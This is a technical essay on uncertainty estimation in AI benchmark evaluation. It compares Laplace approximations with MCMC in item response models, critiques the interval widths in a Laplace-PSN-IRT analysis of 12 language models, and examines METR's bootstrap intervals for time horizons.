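Lovick and colleagues measured the total mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the exact density to the approximate density, averaged over the exact posterior. They computed it separately for each of the 500 parameters, and the results summed to 2.4 nats (units of natural logarithm). The average per parameter is 0.005 nats, which corresponds to a density ratio of 1.005. Over all 500 parameters, this compounds to a ratio of 11.

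The sum equals the divergence between the two joint distributions only if the parameters are independent in both. Here they are correlated, so the joint divergence could be larger or smaller than 2.4. Lovick and colleagues also found a substantial joint mismatch using another check, based on effective sample size.

A joint distribution can be badly wrong even when the interval for each parameter is good. As a simplified example, suppose 100 parameters have independent posteriors with a standard deviation of one, and the Laplace approximation puts every peak 0.2 too high. Each parameter's 95% interval still contains 94.5% of its exact posterior. But the sum of the parameters has a standard deviation of 10 and is 20 too high, an error of two standard deviations, so its nominal 95% interval contains only 48% of the exact posterior. If half the peaks are 0.2 too high and half are 0.2 too low,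 the sum is correct, but the difference between the sums of the two halves is off by two standard deviations.

Several common claims about AI models depend on the joint distribution:

- Differences. Two models that took the same test share the uncertainty about its questions. Suppose their abilities differ by 0.5 and each has a standard deviation of 0.30. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the probability that the higher-scoring model is really better is 99.6%. Someone who sees only the two separate intervals and treats them as independent would get 88%.

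- Rankings. Putting ten models in order takes nine comparisons between neighbours, and all nine must be right. If each is right with probability 95%, independently of the others, the whole order is right with probability 63%. At 93% each, this falls to 52%.

- Maxima. Among 100 independent parameters with the same estimate, the largest true value lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above that estimate. If the standard deviations are 10% too narrow, the calculated figure is 2.26. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous of 100 capabilities would underestimate it, even with every individual estimate centred correctly.

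The Laplace approximation can answer such questions because the inverse Hessian includes the correlations between parameters. In Lovick and colleagues' method, the analyst draws the other 500 parameters from their Gaussian at each sampled μ, then computes the difference, ranking or maximum from each complete draw. The accuracy of the results depends on how well the approximation fits the joint distribution of the parameters.

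The posterior for μ was correct despite the joint mismatch because rescaling the posterior to a total probability of one removes a constant error in log L(μ). Only an error that varies with μ changes the result. Lovick and colleagues built an example where the error does vary. A parameter θ controls the spread of ten hidden values, and each observation depends on its hidden value through a curve that flattens at both ends. For negative θ, the hidden values stay near zero and the Laplace step is accurate. At θ = 3, the error in the log-likelihood is about 20 nats, and the method fails for both θ and the hidden values.

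### How the error grows with the number of parameters

Theoretical results relate the Laplace approximation's error to the number of parameters, d, and the number of observations, n. Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025) compare the strongest of these results in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*. Older proofs required n to be much larger than d³. Newer bounds by Katsevich and by Kasprzak and colleagues limit the total variation distance to d/√n times a model-dependent factor, so if that factor stays bounded, n only has to be much larger than d².

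In the test with 400 test-takers, d/√n is 500/√30,012, or 2.9. Total variation distance cannot exceed one, so the bound gives no guarantee unless the model's factor is well below one. Reducing d/√n to 0.1 would take 25 million responses.

Kasprzak and colleagues' bounds can be computed only for small models. For a logistic regression with five parameters, they needed about 1,300 data points to bring their bound on the error in the mean below the mean itself, and about 3,000 for the equivalent result on the covariance. On a laptop, computing the bounds at 50 sample sizes took 35 minutes with five parameters and more than eight hours with nine.

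A strong prior can reduce the error, because a parameter that the prior tightly constrains adds little to it. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, replaces d with an effective dimension, which counts each parameter by the share of its information that comes from the data. In this model, 75 answers contribute a curvature of about 13.5 to an ability and the prior contributes 1, so each ability counts as 0.93. Each difficulty counts as 0.98. The effective dimension is therefore about 470, only slightly below 500. Katsevich and Spokoiny obtain a bound that does not depend on d for a problem where the prior gets tighter with each successive parameter, but the priors in this test model are all equally wide.

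The individual intervals were much better than these bounds on the joint distribution suggest. Intervals centred on the peak also benefit from symmetry, because skew adds probability beyond one end and removes it beyond the other. Spokoiny proves that for sets symmetric about the peak, the error is of order p³/n instead of √(p³/n), where p is the effective dimension. This is an improvement only when p³ is smaller than n, so it gives no guarantee here. But the same cancellation appears in the table above, where a shift of 0.2 alone lowers coverage by only half a percentage point.

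*The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* gives a formula for the leading error in the Laplace estimate of the posterior mean. For one parameter, the correction adds −V‴/(2V″²) to the peak, where V is the negative log posterior and the derivatives are taken at the peak. For 14 passes in 20 tasks, this moves the estimate from 0.700 to 0.680, and the exact mean is 0.682.

With many parameters, the formula adds a contribution from the uncertainty in every other parameter that affects the same responses. This probably explains why the Laplace approximation was less accurate for the difficulties than for the abilities, even though each difficulty had four times as much data as each ability. The posterior variance is about 0.07 for an ability and 0.02 for a difficulty. Both variances enter the correction to a difficulty, so nearly four-fifths of the shift comes from uncertainty about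 the abilities of the 300 people who answered the question.

### Few test-takers and many questions

AI evaluations usually have the opposite layout, with a handful of models answering hundreds or thousands of questions, so each question has very few answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds in simulations with at least 100 respondents that the uncertainty in item parameters falls as one over the square root of the number of respondents. If the same rule held for smaller groups, going from 400 respondents to ten would make that uncertainty 6.3 times larger, though in practice the prior would limit the increase. The paper also finds that items need fewer respondents if the data record the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of just a pass or fail.

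With this layout, each ability has plenty of data but depends on many poorly known quantities, as each difficulty did in the test model. Suppose ten AI models take a test under the same one-parameter model, and one of them is one unit more able than average. By the correction formula, the joint peak puts its ability about 0.05 too low, however many questions there are. The standard deviation shrinks as questions are added, so the same shift matters more. With 1,000 questions, the shift is about 0.6 standard deviations, and a nominal 95% Laplace interval contains about 90% of the exact posterior. With 10,000 questions, it is almost two standard deviations, and the interval contains roughly half. A larger benchmark would therefore make the Laplace interval for a strong model less reliable.

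A possible remedy, based on the approach of Lovick and colleagues, is to sample the abilities and integrate out only the question parameters. The determinant term should then correct most of the shift. This also takes little computation, because once the abilities are fixed, each question's parameters can be handled separately, without a 500 × 500 matrix.

Their test was favourable in two other ways. The data came from the model they fitted, so the logistic curve was correct by construction. The questions also had no discriminations to estimate. With few answers per question, different combinations of discrimination and difficulty can fit about equally well. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which applies a Laplace approximation to language-model benchmarks, reports a calibration failure in its item parameters. Its final method treats discriminations and guessing rates as known, and reports uncertainty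 only for difficulties and abilities.

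## Twelve language models and 29,309 questions: a Laplace fit to a neural test model

In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (July 2026), Juan Francisco Mandujano Reyes applied a Laplace approximation to the results of 12 language models on 29,309 benchmark questions. His main finding is that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differ in ability with more than 95% probability. This is probably wrong, because his intervals appear to be several times too wide and most pairs are easy to tell apart on these benchmarks.

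### The neural test model

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the underlying model, PSN-IRT (pseudo-Siamese network for item response theory). They collected pass/fail results for 12 language models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Eight of the models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were strong for their time, and four, such as Vicuna-7B, were chosen because they were weak. Mandujano Reyes used a released file with 70% of the questions.

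PSN-IRT adds two parameters per question to the usual logistic curve:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination. The guessing rate, c, is the chance that a very weak model succeeds, which is about 25% for a multiple-choice question with four options. The feasibility, d, is the highest success rate any model can reach. It falls below 100% if the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the guessing rate averaged 15% and the feasibility 64%. But with only 12 answers per question, a low feasibility could also mean that the question was too hard for all 12 models.

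For 29,309 questions and 12 models, the curve has 117,248 unknowns and the table has at most 351,708 answers. PSN-IRT estimates the unknowns with two neural networks. One takes the identity of a language model and outputs its ability, and the other takes the identity of a question and outputs its a, b, c and d. The formula turns these into a predicted chance of success, and training adjusts both networks together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. This gives a single best value for each unknown, with no interval.

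Zhou and colleagues compared PSN-IRT with older ways of fitting the same four-parameter curve, including MCMC. PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70.7% for MCMC. Zhou and colleagues also split the test data in two and checked whether both halves ranked the language models in the same order, but they did not compare credible intervals, so their results don't show whether MCMC or any other method estimates uncertainty accurately.

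### Adding uncertainty after training

The last step in each network is linear. The first network represents each language model by 128 numbers, and the model's ability is a weighted sum of them. A last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian, centred at the trained values, to the weights in this last step only. Each set of weights drawn from the Gaussian gives a set of abilities or question parameters.

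Everything before the final layer stays at its trained value, as if it were known exactly. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives the formula, which assigns uncertainty only to the last layer. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, recommend this version for trained neural networks because it adds almost no computation. In their image-classification tests, it usually did better than a Laplace approximation over all the weights. However, they judged it by the quality of its predictions, not by whether intervals for individual parameters were right.

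Fixing the earlier layers probably loses little for the abilities, because 128 weights are enough to vary 12 abilities independently, but it is a drastic simplification for the questions. All 29,309 difficulties depend on the same final weights, and the approximation treats the 128 numbers that distinguish one question from another as exactly known, although the network learned them from at most 12 answers per question.

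Mandujano Reyes also fits the abilities and the question parameters separately, holding each fixed when computing the uncertainty in the other. An ordinary Laplace approximation would carry uncertainty about the questions over into the abilities, but this one does not.

### Which parameters could vary

Mandujano Reyes tested the approximation on 5,000 held-out answers, using two measures. One is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the models' actual success rate, with predictions grouped by probability. An error of 0.05 means the two differ by five percentage points on average. When only ability varied between draws, the error was about 0.05 to 0.07. When discrimination and difficulty varied together, it was 0.18 to 0.26, and fitting the approximation to ten times as much data did not help. With discrimination fixed and only difficulty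 varying, the error fell to about 0.08.

The second measure, log loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result. Lower is better. The last column converts each loss back into a typical (geometric mean) probability.

| What varies between draws | Log loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained values only) | 0.285 | 75% |
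| Ability | 0.258 | 77% |
| Difficulty | 0.293 | 75% |
| Discrimination and difficulty | 0.383 | 68% |
| Both sides, from two separate fits | 0.390 | 68% |
| Both sides, from one joint fit | 0.467 | 63% |

Letting discrimination and difficulty vary together gave worse predictions than ignoring uncertainty. Mandujano Reyes therefore fixed a, c and d at their trained values and let only ability and difficulty vary in the rest of the paper. The table has no row for that combination.

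The best losses are also lower than expected from the earlier PSN-IRT results. A well-calibrated forecaster who is wrong 20% of the time, as PSN-IRT was in Zhou and colleagues' tests, cannot have a log loss below 0.277. More of the data may have gone into training this time. Or some of the held-out answers may also have been in the training data, which would make the calibration look better than it is.

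### Why discrimination times difficulty is a problem

The curve depends on a and b only through the product a(θ − b). Suppose that several language models of nearly equal ability answer a question, that guessing and feasibility play no role, and that the models succeed about 88% of the time. The product must then be about 2. A discrimination a of 1 with a gap θ − b of 2 fits the data, but so does a discrimination of 2 with a gap of 1, or 4 with 0.5. The pairs of a and b that fit lie along a curve.

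A Gaussian can only stretch along a straight line. If the peak is at a = 1.41 and θ − b = 1.41, the line that touches the curve there has a = 1.41 + t and θ − b = 1.41 − t. The product a(θ − b) along this line is about 2 − t², so it falls in both directions.

| t | Discrimination | Gap θ − b on the line | Chance of success on the line | Gap that would keep the chance at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
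| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 88% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.41 | 73% | 0.83 |
| −1 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 73% | 4.83 |
| 2 | 3.41 | −0.59 | 12% | 0.59 |

If t has a standard deviation of one, the average prediction over the draws is 72% instead of 88%. On a question that the models usually fail, the same effect raises the prediction towards 50%. Mandujano Reyes found this pattern when both sides varied. The models succeeded more often than predicted on questions with high predicted success, and less often than predicted on questions with low predicted success.

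The exact posterior follows the curve, so both parameters can vary under MCMC without this problem. Slopes and difficulties are also correlated in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI fits that model with MCMC.

In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) studied a similar failure in a classifier with two parameters. They drew 100,000 samples from the exact posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that it was skewed, while the Laplace Gaussian was symmetric and extended into regions that the data ruled out. Draws from those regions gave extremely wrong predictions. To fix this, they kept the Gaussian but replaced the function with its linear approximation around the peak before making predictions. In the example above, the linear approximation to the product is 2 + 1.41t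 − 1.41t = 2, so every draw predicts 88%.

Daxberger and colleagues say this substitution makes no difference for a last-layer approximation, because a network's output is normally linear in its final weights. PSN-IRT is an exception, since it multiplies two of the final layer's outputs. The linear approximation might therefore have corrected the predictions while still letting discrimination vary.

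Holding discrimination constant also corrects the predictions, but it removes real uncertainty. In the example, if the discrimination could be anywhere from 1 to 2, the gap could be anywhere from 2 down to 1. With discrimination fixed at 1.41, the gap is 1.41 and nearly all of that range disappears. The discriminations in PSN-IRT are far from certain. When Zhou and colleagues retrained it on random subsets of 30%, 50% and 70% of the questions, the new discriminations correlated at only 0.74 to 0.82 with the originals, although the answers to the remaining questions had not changed.

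### Are only two pairs distinguishable?

Fixing the question parameters should make the ability intervals too narrow, if anything. Yet Mandujano Reyes reports that 64 of 66 pairs are indistinguishable and that the 95% intervals of all neighbours in the ranking overlap. (Overlap alone proves little, because two 95% intervals can overlap when the difference between the models is well established.)

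The raw pass rates lead to a very different conclusion. Each language model answered up to 29,309 questions, and about 20,000 would remain if a third were set aside for testing. At a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20,000), or 0.32 percentage points. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.46 points if their results are independent, and less if they tend to fail the same questions. With a gap of 0.75 points, there is therefore a 95% probability that the higher-scoring model has the higher pass rate.

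Most gaps between models are much larger than 0.75 points. Zhou and colleagues report a variance of 0.0010 in the strong models' scores, a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the scores are roughly normal, only about 13% of pairs of strong models, or about 4 of 28, would be within 0.75 points of each other. Including weak models raises the standard deviation to 21 points, so a strong model should be easy to distinguish from a weak one. By this rough calculation, about 60 of the 66 pairs are distinguishable.

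*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same pass rate can have different IRT abilities if they fail questions with different discriminations. Ability is harder to estimate for a model that passes or fails nearly every question.

These differences cannot explain why the intervals in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* are so wide. The estimated abilities run from −7.43 to 6.78, and the top three are all at least 3.47, the 75th percentile, so the weakest model is at least 10.9 units below each of them. Only two pairs passed the 95% test, so at least one of these three comparisons failed it. A gap of at least 10.9 units fails only if the standard deviation of the difference is more than 10.9/1.645, or 6.6 units. On a question with a discrimination of one, a 6.6-unit rise in ability takes a model from a 50% chance of success to 99.9%.

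The same paper's figures imply a much smaller uncertainty. Fisher information measures how much an answer to a question reveals about ability, and the variance of an ability estimate is at most one divided by the total information. At the strongest model's ability, 12% of the questions have an information of at least 0.0001. If we count only those questions and assign each the minimum value, 20,000 answers give a total of 0.24, so the standard deviation is at most 2.0. The same calculation for the weakest model gives at most 1.3. The difference between the two ability estimates then has a standard deviation of at most 2.4, roughly a third of what the reported result requires.

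The intervals may be too wide because the Laplace step used only part of the data. Mandujano Reyes mentions increasing the data for the question parameters tenfold, so his first fit of those parameters used at most a tenth of the answers. If he did the same for the abilities, their standard deviations would be about three times too large, close to the discrepancy here. With so little data, the result would also depend heavily on the prior, whose width the paper does not give. Daxberger and colleagues advise tuning this width. Simplifying the Hessian, which is common for neural networks, could also have widened the intervals.

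Zhou and colleagues' split-half test is further evidence that the ranking is more certain than the intervals imply. Each half had about 4,200 answers per language model. The PSN-IRT rankings from the two halves agreed on all 66 pairs of models, and the MCMC rankings agreed on 65. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if noise in the answers made the order of 64 pairs uncertain.

The order of the models could still change on other benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues compared the pass-rate ranking with a ranking based on human preferences from two public leaderboards. For the seven strong models they could compare, the reported correlation means that the two rankings put only 13 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order. More questions of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement, and the Laplace intervals do not measure it.

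Intervals that are too wide can also lead to unsafe decisions. If a developer must repeat its safety tests whenever a new model is clearly more capable than the last one, these intervals would rarely trigger a test.

### Good predictions with the wrong intervals

The ability intervals can be far too wide even though the predictions from the same draws were reasonably well calibrated. A prediction averages over the posterior, and this average may change little when the posterior gets wider. Suppose a language model's estimated ability is one unit above a question's difficulty, and the question's discrimination is one. The predicted chance of success is 73% if the standard deviation of the ability is 0.1, and 70% if it is 1.0. The interval is ten times wider in the second case, but the prediction differs by only three percentage points, which is less than the calibration error that Mandujano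 Reyes counts as good.

The drop in log loss from 0.285 to 0.258 is weak evidence that the ability intervals have the right width. PSN-IRT estimates four parameters for each question from at most 12 answers, so the predictions from its trained values are likely to be overconfident. Adding spread to the abilities makes the predictions less extreme, which could lower the log loss even if the abilities were already known precisely.

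Coverage needs a separate test. This could be a simulation with known abilities, like the one Bowyer and colleagues ran for pass rates, or a comparison with intervals from a long MCMC run on the same four-parameter model. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* includes neither. MCMC on all 117,248 unknowns would be slow, but running it on a few hundred questions would show whether the ability intervals are several times too wide.

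A large simulation study suggests that the point estimates need checking too. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares MCMC, marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese network under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few language models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions apply to a group of eight strong and four weak models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies IRT to 192 language models on more than 5,000 safety questions, which gives each question 16 times as many answers as twelve models would.

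### Choosing a smaller test

Mandujano Reyes also used the posterior to choose a small set of questions that would rank the models almost as well as the full set. The usual method picks the questions with the highest Fisher information at one reference ability. With the trained values, 88% of the questions provided almost no information (under 0.0001) at the strongest model's ability. Averaging the information over the posterior for difficulty reduced this share to 6.5%.

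Some of that improvement may come from posteriors that are too wide. Ignoring guessing and feasibility, a question with a discrimination of 1.3 and a difficulty of −0.7 has an information of about 0.0001 at an ability of 6.78. If its difficulty had a standard deviation of 3, a few draws would put the difficulty close to the model's ability. Those draws would raise the average information to about 0.01, so the question would look a hundred times more useful only because its difficulty was uncertain.

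With subsets of 50 to 1,000 questions, the averaged criterion recovered the full ranking better than the usual criterion in 8 of 10 comparisons. Random selection did at least as well as the averaged criterion in 9 of the 10 and nearly tied with it in the other. With 1,000 random questions and re-estimated abilities, the rank correlation with the full ranking was above 0.99, so on average fewer than one of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

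Mandujano Reyes attributes this to an easy target, since the full ranking came from the same fitted model that scored the subsets. When Zhou and colleagues used the human-preference ranking as the target, selecting questions by Fisher information did much better than selecting them at random. For the strong models, 1,000 selected questions gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with human preferences, compared with 0.24 for 1,000 random ones. Mandujano Reyes could not repeat that test because several of the older models were no longer on the public leaderboards.

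## METR's time horizons, fitted one AI model at a time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon should pass about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, though it may finish them in minutes. The neural test model had four parameters for every question, but METR uses human time in place of a difficulty parameter, which leaves only two unknowns for each AI model.

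### The curve and the bootstrap

METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take people between a second and 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid experts to attempt the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others, it used an expert's estimate of the time. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times.

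In a note of 20 March 2026 by Alexander Barry, METR gives the chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the AI model's 50% horizon and β is its slope. This is the item response curve with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the test-taker instead of the item. On tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, a model succeeds 80% of the time if β = 1 and 70% of the time if β = 0.6.

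METR chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ w [S log P + (1 − S) log(1 − P)],

where the sum runs over tasks, S is the share of attempts that the AI model passed, and w is one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has the weight of four single tasks.

METR computes the intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. It then recomputes the weights, refits the curve and repeats the process many times. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR, says the whole analysis takes about 300,000 logistic fits. METR fits each AI model separately, whereas a Bayesian reanalysis of the same data fits them jointly.

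### What a plain Laplace interval would leave out

With two unknowns, the Hessian is a 2 × 2 matrix, and a Laplace interval would take one fit instead of thousands. It is harder to choose a likelihood whose curvature reflects the actual uncertainty. METR's weights set the relative influence of the tasks, but their overall size is arbitrary. Doubling every weight doesn't change the best-fitting curve, but it narrows the Laplace interval by a factor of √2.

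Repeated attempts at one task usually end the same way, so dropping the weights and counting each AI model's roughly 1,800 attempts as independent results would overstate the amount of data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures. If attempts were independent given the fitted curve, about 60% would be.

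METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on each of the mixed tasks was 50%, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 2/3. Eight attempts at a task then give as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 2/3), or about 1.4, independent ones. By this rough estimate, an interval that treated all eight as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.4.

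Counting each task once, as METR's formula does, avoids most of this problem, but tasks within a family are also similar, so an agent that solves one often solves the others. METR gives a family of 16 tasks a total weight of four, a compromise between one, which would be right if the tasks were near-copies, and 16, which would be right if they were unrelated. The bootstrap handles this dependence more directly because it keeps or drops whole families.

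The remedy here is a different likelihood, not MCMC. In one of their models, Nguyen and Fithian give each task a difficulty made up of a smooth function of human time, a shift shared by its family and a shift of its own. They also let attempts at the same task be correlated. The curvature of that likelihood would reflect both kinds of dependence. An analyst who wants to keep METR's simple curve can instead use a cluster-robust standard error, which combines the Hessian with a measure of how much the fit's gradient varies between families.

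### When an AI model solves nearly every task

Suppose ten tasks each take a person 16 hours and β is known to be 1. An AI model with a time horizon of h hours then has a chance of h/(h + 16) of passing each task. If it passes all ten, the likelihood is (h/(h + 16))¹⁰, which keeps rising toward 1 as h grows. The likelihood is about 0.001 at 16 hours, 0.39 at 160 hours and 0.91 at 1,600 hours. The data therefore rule out a horizon of 16 hours but barely distinguish 160 hours from 16,000. Laplace approximation can't be used here because the likelihood has no peak.

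If there is one failure in ten, the peak returns, at 144 hours. With a flat prior on log h, the Laplace interval runs from 18 to about 1,140 hours, while the exact interval runs from 32 to about 5,700 hours. Both ends of the Laplace interval are too low, the upper end by a factor of five.

METR's published intervals became lopsided in this way as AI models' time horizons approached the length of the suite's longest tasks. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). An interval symmetric in log h would have equal ratios in the last two columns.

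| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

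For o3, a Laplace interval of the right width on the log scale would be almost identical to the bootstrap interval. For Opus 4.6, a symmetric interval with the same lower end would have an upper end of 27 hours instead of 66. If a developer had promised extra safeguards once the upper end reached 40 hours, roughly a working week, only the bootstrap interval would trigger them.

The upper end of the interval is so high because few tasks are long enough to limit it. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. She counts 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

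The bootstrap also breaks down when an AI model's failures are confined to a few families. Suppose they all fall in three of the 79. A resample of 79 families includes none of those three with probability (76/79)⁷⁹, or 4.7%. Such resamples contain no failures, so they have no finite horizon. Because they make up more than 2.5% of the total, the upper end of the 95% interval is infinite. An infinite upper end at least makes the problem obvious, whereas a Laplace fit to the same data would return a finite one.

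On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. It updated the suite on 20 November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones did and some are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the old suite. At that rate, the frontier horizon would grow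 from 40 hours to 160 in a little over seven months, so the new suite will soon need longer tasks.

### From the slope to an 80% horizon

Many uses of AI need more than an even chance of success, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β).

This example uses invented values of h = 12 hours, held fixed, and β = 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are close to the real values for Opus 4.6, since METR's estimates of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% imply a slope β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon in the example is 1.19 hours. Several methods can turn the uncertainty in β into an interval for this horizon.

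| Method | 95% interval for the 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight-line approximation to the horizon | 0.29 to 2.09 hours |
| Straight-line approximation to its logarithm | 0.56 to 2.53 hours |
| Formula applied to β's own interval | 0.39 to 2.10 hours |

The straight-line approximations, known as the delta method, multiply β's standard deviation by the slope of the formula at β = 0.6. On the log scale that slope is log 4/β², or 3.85, which gives a standard deviation of 0.385 for the logarithm of the horizon. But the slope changes quickly, from 8.5 at the lower end of β's interval to 2.2 at the upper end, so the horizon falls further at low β and rises less at high β than the straight line predicts.

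The third row is exact if β has a Gaussian posterior. The horizon always increases with β, so the ends of β's interval, 0.404 and 0.796, map to the ends of the horizon's interval. Under that posterior, the interval from the log-scale approximation has 7.0% of the probability below it and 0.2% above it, instead of 2.5% on each side.

When h is uncertain too, the analyst needs to fit the Gaussian to h and β together, draw several thousand pairs, apply the formula to each pair, and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. This works equally well with draws from a Laplace approximation or from MCMC. It takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use a straight-line approximation instead.

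The pairs of h and β have to keep the correlation between the two parameters. A curve that passes through a 60% success rate at six hours reaches 50% at 11.8 hours if β = 0.6 and at 9.2 hours if β = 0.95, so for a strong AI model a shallow slope tends to come with a long 50% horizon. A longer 50% horizon raises the 80% horizon, while a shallower slope lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel. If log h has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of −0.7 with β, the logarithm of the 80% horizon has a standard deviation of about 0.30, compared with about 0.56 if h and β were drawn independently.

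Computing the horizon from draws of β does not correct a poor Gaussian approximation to β itself. Fitting a Gaussian to log β instead, with the equivalent standard deviation of 0.167, would give a range of 0.49 to 2.27 hours. The log scale becomes necessary when β is less certain. With β at 0.6 ± 0.3, about 2% of the draws would have a negative slope, which would mean that the AI model does better on longer tasks. For those draws, the formula would put the 80% horizon above the 50% horizon.

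The problem grows with the required reliability. With the same invented values, the 99% horizon is 20 seconds, and β's interval alone gives it a range from half a second to over two minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. The METR post estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. It also cautions that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The same slope has to describe both ends of the curve, so an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks.

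### How much the other choices matter

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its estimates change under other reasonable assumptions. Much of the note is about Opus 4.6 because it was the strongest AI model at the time, so its estimate depended most on the assumptions.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | Also large |
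| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Correcting the regularisation mistake | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Leaving out public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, mostly 5–10% either way for others | Down for most recent AI models |
| Noise in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% (0% to 60%) | Up by perhaps 20% (0% to 50%) |

METR's published intervals include only the first row. The change from the older suite of 170 tasks to the current 228 is a direct example of what that row describes. According to METR, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the tasks were in both suites. METR also changed the software that runs the agents. On the old tasks alone, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes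 with the new software, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, though some of the change was run-to-run noise.

The regularisation mistake was a penalty on β² in the fitting code, which METR effectively removed on 3 March 2026. The penalty was equivalent to a bell-curve prior on the slope, centred on zero. It made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones. With this prior, a Laplace approximation and a long MCMC run would both have reproduced the error.

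Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. With a 12-hour horizon, the curve gives a one-minute task a 1.9% chance of failure if β = 0.6 and 0.14% if β = 1, so a failure on that task is strong evidence against the steeper curve. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model now had more successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The two new horizons imply a slope of about 0.9, well outside the 95% interval in the invented example.

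METR tried eleven other curves, including some with thicker tails and some with no fixed formula. It compared them by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models did best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope predicts better, then improved on it by using a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. They found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. The flexible curve moved some GPT-4-era horizons outside METR's 95% intervals, but for the strongest AI models the new curves were almost the same as the old ones.

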